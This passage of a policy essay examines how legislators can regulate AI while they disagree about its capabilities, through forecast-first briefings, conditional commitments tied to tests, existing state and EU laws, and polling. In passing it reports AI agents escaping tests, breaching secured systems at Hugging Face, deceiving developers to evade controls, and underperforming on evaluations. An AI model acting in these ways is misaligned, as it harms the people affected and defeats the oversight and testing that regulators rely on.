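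Government institutes can test models that legislators never see, but ministers decide what these institutes are for. In 2025, Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute, and the United States renamed its own the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Such changes give opposition members a reason to ask who chose the tests, even though a new name doesn't make the results less accurate.

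About 100 experts contributed to the first International AI Safety Report, published in January 2025. Its editors added shorter updates that autumn because AI was changing too quickly for a yearly report. In September 2025, the White House science adviser Michael Kratsios told the United Nations that the United States rejected efforts by international bodies to assert centralised control over AI. A legislator who agrees with him may not read even an up-to-date report, although summarising research isn't control.

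The most promising arrangement would combine these sources. A legislative science office could keep a two-page list of independent test results, including failures, and update it every three months. The institutes could supply results that nobody else can get, and each member's own staff could explain what the list means for a particular bill. Members of both parties would then at least be arguing from the same test results.

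### A briefing that starts with a forecast

An official who records a forecast before a briefing can't later believe that she knew the answer all along. This is one way to run it, in about 45 minutes with a shorter meeting six months later:

1. An independent tester prepares 50 tasks typical of a legislative office, such as finding the laws a bill would amend, and runs a named model on them. Experienced staff do the same tasks.
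2. The official writes down, alone, how many she thinks the model passed. She also forecasts how many the best available model will pass in six months, with a range she is 80% sure of. The briefer makes the same six-month forecast and seals it.
3. On a separate sheet, she rates how dangerous AI is and says which measures she supports.
4. The briefer shows her all the results, including the failures and the scores of the staff.
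5. She revises her six-month forecast and her answers on the separate sheet. Nobody asks her to defend any of them.
6. Six months later, on a date already in her diary, the tester runs the best available model on 50 new tasks of similar difficulty. She and the briefer open their forecasts together, and she fills in the separate sheet again.

In an invented example, a policymaker guesses that a model passed 15 tasks, when it actually passed 32. She then raises her forecast of the best model's score in six months from 18 to 35, with a range of 30 to 40. The briefer's sealed forecast is 47. Six months later, the best model passes 43 tasks. Her written forecast was eight tasks too low, and the briefer's was four too high. Chance alone could easily move such a score by three tasks either way, so neither should read much into a near miss.

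The briefer's forecast matters because officials hear from many people who make confident claims about AI and never check whether they were right. If the model had passed only 33 tasks, the official would have been nearly right, and would have had good reason to discount what the briefer told her next.

The official's guesses should be private because of what happened when the Danish councillors had to justify their answers. If she announces a low number in front of colleagues, she has a position to defend. She should keep the sheets herself, since a journalist could make a story out of a bad guess. A staff member should attend both meetings in case she changes committee or loses her seat.

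The separate sheet keeps a policymaker's beliefs about AI capabilities apart from her views on policy. If she doubles her estimate of what AI can do and still opposes regulation, the briefing has succeeded. A lobbyist might consider that a failure, so a science office is a better choice to run the session.

Nobody has shown that making a forecast first helps people learn. In Briscese and List's experiment, every official made a forecast, including those who never saw the results, so there was no comparison group without one. A science office could test this by asking a random half of the participating officials to forecast before they see the results. At the second meeting, it would ask all of them to recall the first results and predict the new ones. If the two halves did equally well, later briefings could skip the first forecast and save ten minutes.

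## What can governments do while people still disagree?

Governments don't have to wait until everyone agrees about AI. Some measures are cheap enough that even a sceptic should want them, and others can be designed to take effect only if a test shows that AI can do what sceptics doubt. More modestly, most AI laws so far produce evidence about what AI can do and leave developers or officials to decide how to respond.

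### A rule that waits for a result

A *conditional commitment* is a rule, fixed in advance, that requires a stated action once someone measures a stated capability. A legislature could write one about hacking like this (the numbers are invented):

1. The capability is breaking into a simulated company network without human help.
2. The tester is a government institute, which gets each model before release and chooses networks the developer hasn't seen.
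3. The threshold is 10 successes in 50 attempts, with the model's safeguards switched off.
4. If a model reaches the threshold, the developer must keep it from the public until the institute has tried and failed to get around its safeguards.
5. Six months later, a legislative committee reviews the results and decides whether to keep, change or repeal the rule.

A legislator who thinks AI hacking is hype can vote for this because she expects no model to reach 10, and so can a colleague who expects one to reach it by spring. They have to agree on what would count as a success, which is easier than agreeing on how likely a success is. If no model comes close, the sceptic will also have official test results to support her view.

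A rule that depends on a measurement has to specify in advance which number counts. Estimates of GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon varied so much with how METR counted cheating that a rule taking effect at 40 hours could have applied or not, depending on the method. Similarly, Anthropic has promised stronger security by the time AI doubles the pace of its research, but METR's estimate of the speed-up is too uncertain to show whether that has happened.

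### When the disagreement matters

Suppose a preparation costs 1 unit and would halve a loss of 50. It saves 25 if the loss would otherwise happen, so its expected benefit is 25 times the probability of the loss. The preparation is worth buying if that probability is above 4%. At 5%, for example, the expected benefit is 1.25, while at 3% it is 0.75, which is less than the preparation costs.

The preparation is worth buying if the probability is above 4%, so a disagreement about the probability matters only when one person's estimate is above 4% and the other's is below. Two people whose estimates are 5% and 60% disagree enormously about AI, but both should buy the preparation. Neither should if their estimates are 0.1% and 3%.

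Cheaper preparations break even at lower probabilities, so more people can agree on them. The sceptics in Rosenberg and Karger's project put existential risk at 0.12%. Even at that probability, the expected benefit in this example would be 0.03, enough to justify a preparation that costs 0.02.

Waiting for a test can also make an expensive preparation acceptable. Suppose a sceptic thinks there is a 6% chance that AI will gain some dangerous ability, and a worried colleague thinks the chance is 40%. Both think the ability would lead to the loss half the time, so they put the probability of the loss at 3% and 20%. A test costs 0.1, and the government pays for the preparation only if the test finds the ability. These are the expected gains after costs.

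| Policy | Sceptic | Worried colleague |
|---|---|---|
| Prepare now | −0.25 | +4.00 |
| Wait for a test that always finds the ability | +0.59 | +4.50 |
| Wait for a test that finds it half the time | +0.25 | +2.20 |

The sceptic should prefer the conditional rule to preparing now, even if the test is poor. Her colleague should prefer it only if the test would find the ability at least 89% of the time. The quality of the test therefore matters more to the person who is worried, though people usually argue the reverse. A reasonable compromise is to make the cheap preparations now and leave the expensive ones until a test finds the ability.

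The example assumes that preparation still works if it starts after the test, and it leaves out false alarms, each of which would waste 1 unit.

### Objections to the cost

A sceptic who is sure that no model will reach the threshold can still have good reasons to vote against the rule. The tests cost money and take developers' time. A critic such as Bender might add that a law about imaginary dangers draws attention away from present harms and helps companies present their products as powerful.

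Industry objects mostly to having many different rules. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) describes a December panel at which Matt Schruers of the Computer & Communications Industry Association said that inconsistent state requirements are especially costly for smaller businesses. That is plausible for AI laws in general, but less so for the state laws on the most powerful models, because most of the duties in those laws apply only to companies with annual revenue above $500 million.

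The CCIA's chief economist has also estimated that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). About $561 billion of that is extra tax revenue from faster adoption of AI. Anyone who thinks AI's capabilities are overstated should find this estimate unconvincing, because they would expect faster adoption to bring in very little extra revenue.

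### What the existing laws do

| Instrument | Status in December 2026 | Evidence it produces | Who sees the evidence | What happens next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, rules on general-purpose models | Enforceable since August | Outside tests, monitoring, incident reports | European Commission | The Commission decides, and can order a recall |
| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Risk assessments, incident reports | The public sees summaries, and the state sees more | The developer must follow its own published rules |
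| Illinois SB 315 | Takes effect on 1 January 2027, with audits from 2028 | The same, plus yearly outside audits | State agencies, with some publication | The same as in New York |
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Published safety frameworks, incident reports | The public sees the frameworks | No automatic action at a measured capability |
| White House accord | Voluntary, signed in September | Internal monitoring, outside assessments | A committee of each company's board | Each company promises to fix problems |

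None of these sets a measured capability at which a government must act.

The European Union has the strongest powers. The Commission can demand documents from developers, evaluate their models itself and require them to reduce risks. A spokesman said in September that the Commission can restrict, withdraw or recall a model "in extreme cases" (Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). Fines for inadequate safeguards can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

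The European Commission's AI Office sent developers its first formal questions in late August, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. In November, it sent OpenAI and Anthropic more questions about agents that had escaped from tests. The commissioner responsible, Henna Virkkunen, said that companies had filed incident reports but that the Commission had learned of some cases from the press, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). She added that companies sometimes don't know what their own agents are doing, which limits what a duty to report can reveal.

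Regulators can act on a company's warnings about its own AI without deciding whether they are true. Virkkunen said such warnings could be marketing, but that a company that calls its system very dangerous shouldn't put it on the market (cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen*). This approach might discourage companies from giving warnings, so it is safer if they are also required to publish test results.

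New York's law makes a company's own promises legally binding. Large developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations must publish a framework describing how they define and assess dangerous capabilities and what they do when a model has them. The state can fine a developer up to $1 million for breaking its framework and up to $3 million for each later violation, according to National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*. The EU's maximum fine for a company with a turnover of €10 billion would be €300 million, roughly a hundred times New York's $3 million.

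The New York State Assembly's version of the bill also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless they were reasonable and made in good faith. As written, the ban covers exaggerating the danger as well as hiding it, so a sceptic who thinks the warnings are advertising has a reason to support the law.

The same text keeps much of the best evidence from the public. Developers send the state summaries of the risks from models they use internally, usually every three months, but the public cannot obtain these summaries or incident reports through freedom-of-information requests. From 2028, the state will publish only combined, anonymous information about incidents in a yearly report. Some of this secrecy protects security, but it also means doubters will have to trust officials who have seen the reports. *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide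 Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) proposes a secure channel for sharing the reports between states, which would let more officials see them but would not give the public access.

The law's definition of an incident is narrow too. In the Assembly text, losing control of a model counts only if it causes death or injury, and a catastrophic risk involves more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. The Hugging Face breach apparently met neither condition. OpenAI might have had to report it under another clause, which covers models that deceive their developer to get around its controls, but lawyers could dispute whether that clause applies.

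Illinois and California use nearly the same definitions and thresholds as New York, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). This weakens the complaint about inconsistent rules, though developers have 15 days to report an incident in California and 72 hours in the other two states. Illinois also requires a yearly audit by an independent third party, the first such requirement in any state (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The audit checks whether a company followed its own rules, so a company that set its threshold too high could still pass.

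New York could get more direct evidence from a new centre at Binghamton University, which will evaluate advanced AI systems independently and help the state review companies' frameworks (The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*).

On 29 September, President Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed a one-page White House accord. The companies agreed to monitor their models, have internal teams and outside auditors check the controls, and report to a board committee. According to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), the accord says only that it may make sense to turn these steps into law over time. The accord names no common auditor or test method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out, so each company could pass a different audit. In *Schellman CEO*, Desai (2026) complains of a loophole in the accord, though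 her company sells AI audits and would gain from stricter rules. California enacted laws in October that set up a process for approving AI auditors.

Congress may go further. The FRONTIER Act, a House bill, would let the commerce secretary suspend a model that "presents an imminent catastrophic risk", according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). Its Democratic co-author, Lori Trahan, is rewriting it, and her Republican co-author hasn't accepted the changes (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). Democrats won both houses in November, but they still have to deal with a Republican president.

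The suspension power would be useful in an emergency, but it has the same weakness as the EU's powers, because a secretary who thinks AI is overhyped is unlikely to find an imminent catastrophic risk. A fixed threshold would bind a sceptical secretary and a fearful one equally, which is its main advantage while people disagree. Another bill, Representative Ted Lieu's AI Kill Switch Act, would require companies to be able to shut their systems down. Governments can demand this preparation now, because a company should be able to turn off a product that is merely unreliable as well as one that is dangerous.

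### A company that revised its own rule

Anthropic's 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy was the industry's best-known conditional commitment. It included a pledge to pause development if the company's safeguards weren't adequate for what its models could do. Anthropic dropped that pledge when it rewrote the policy in February 2026. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (February 2026) reports that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

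The new condition depends on other companies, so testing Anthropic's own model cannot show whether it is met. Anthropic also judges the size of its own lead. People who supported the old policy because it tied an action to a measurement have good reason to feel let down.

But the reason for the change is serious. If one company stops and its rivals don't, the pause may give the lead to a less careful company and make nobody safer. This is a reason to put such commitments into law, so that they bind the rivals too. That doesn't fully solve the problem, since an American law doesn't bind a Chinese company, but American companies could no longer use their American rivals as an excuse to continue.

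New York's law wouldn't have stopped the revision. A developer that makes a material change to its framework must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days, and can then follow the weaker rule without a fine. A stronger law could delay any weakening by six months or require a regulator's consent. Companies would probably respond by promising less from the start, so the government would have to set a minimum.

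Some revisions are sensible, because a threshold written in 2023 may measure the wrong thing by 2026. Scheduled reviews exist so that people can update a rule using what they have learned. If a company can instead revise its rule at any time, it may do so just as the rule is about to cost it money.

### What voters support, and how pollsters ask

American voters generally support safety rules for AI, though the size of the majority depends on the question. AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports a June poll of 1,007 likely voters from online panels that people choose to join. The institute favours stronger oversight. Its questions produced these results, among others:

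| Choice or proposal | For | Against, or for the alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Mandatory standards or no regulation | 78% | 8% |
| Mandatory standards or a ban on more powerful AI | 66% | 21% |
| Required or voluntary government review | 65% | 22% |
| National-security testing by the government | 59% | 23% |

The 78% figure is the least informative because the question asked people to choose between standards that would stop AI from helping to make bioweapons and leaving all responsibility for illegal activity with users. Few people would choose the second option, whatever they thought of AI. The choice between required and voluntary review is closer to what Congress is debating.

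Support for a policy can depend heavily on the alternative offered. In the same poll, 57% preferred banning local data centres to having them without AI rules, but only 38% preferred a ban to having them with rules.

On one question that came close to a conditional commitment, 82% agreed that companies shouldn't build AI smarter than humans until they can demonstrate control over it. Someone who thinks such AI is impossible loses nothing by agreeing, so the result is compatible with any belief about capabilities. But the question's wording included no downsides, and people tend to agree with statements that sound agreeable.

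Support for rules doesn't seem to depend much on thinking AI is capable. Democrats are less likely than Republicans to say AI beats professionals at software, yet 82% of Democrats and 77% of Republicans chose standards over no regulation. These are averages for large groups, so they can't show what individuals who doubt AI's capabilities want.

*Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) is Bryson Gillette's survey of 2,000 adults, published by the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for stricter control of advanced AI. The survey scored people on 16 questions about what AI can already do. The 24% with high scores were more likely to support strong regulation, but even among the 15% with low scores, slow and heavily regulated development was the most popular approach.

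The score can't separate people who underrate AI from people who overrate it, because someone who thinks AI can't deceive people loses a point, and so does someone who thinks it has real emotions. High scorers also tended to be older and better educated, which might explain some of their views. A better survey would ask people how many of ten tasks a named system can do, then ask whether they support a rule that applies now and one that applies only after a test. If the second rule works as intended, people who doubt AI's capabilities should support it nearly as much as everyone else.

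Voters who want rules may still distrust the people who would enforce them. In its May poll, CBS News found that two-thirds of Americans doubted that government policy would make sure AI is used appropriately. That is another reason to name an independent tester in the law and publish the tester's findings.

### Gamed, late or blind

Companies have an incentive to keep a model just under a threshold that would delay its release. They could choose a weak harness for the test, which can lower the score considerably, as GPT-6 Astra's two very different scores on the same puzzles suggest. They could also train the model to do badly on the tasks they expect, or the model might underperform without being trained to. The tester should therefore keep the tasks secret, use the strongest setup it can find, and test the model again after release. Letting companies write their own thresholds, as New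 York does, makes gaming much easier because a company can choose a high one.

Developers can also game a proxy for capability. New York's law does not cover a developer that trains a dangerous model with slightly fewer than 10²⁶ operations, and most of the law's duties do not apply to a developer with revenue of $400 million.

Thresholds can also come too late. If a capability doubles every four months and a safeguard takes a year to build, the capability will grow eightfold in that year, so the rule should take effect at an eighth of the dangerous level. Time horizons have been doubling at about that rate, though nobody knows how well they track any particular danger. Illinois's first audits can't begin until 18 months after the governor signed the law. The Utah legislator Doug Fiefia said "Three years is a lifetime in AI" at a December debate about a bill that would block state AI rules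 for three years (Keith).

A threshold can also be too low or too vague. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September, defines superintelligence partly by the ability to speed up AI research and to get into secured systems without permission. METR estimates that Anthropic's models already speed up AI research, and OpenAI's agents got into secured systems at Hugging Face without permission. The bill has other criteria, which today's systems may not meet. Still, a sceptic who voted for it on the assumption that superintelligence is science fiction could find that it applies sooner than they expected.

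The most serious objection is that the tests may not work. OpenAI has proposed a federal law on these lines, but *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Institute for Security and Technology, 2026) argues that the proposed evaluations, comparable reports and audits all depend on groundwork that the proposal leaves out. The EU has a similar problem, since its AI Office is still asking experts how evaluators should work inside companies, months after the office's powers took effect.

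A rule can specify in advance what happens if nobody can run a valid test. Sceptics would not accept treating the threshold as crossed, because a product could then be stopped just because nobody knew how to test it. But if the threshold were treated as not crossed, companies would benefit from making their models hard to test. A fairer default is to require light measures, such as closer monitoring and a limited release, until the tester has a working test, and to keep more burdensome measures for a positive result. Incidents should also count, so that if an agent breaks into a real company, the government can act without waiting for it to succeed in 10 of 50 simulations.
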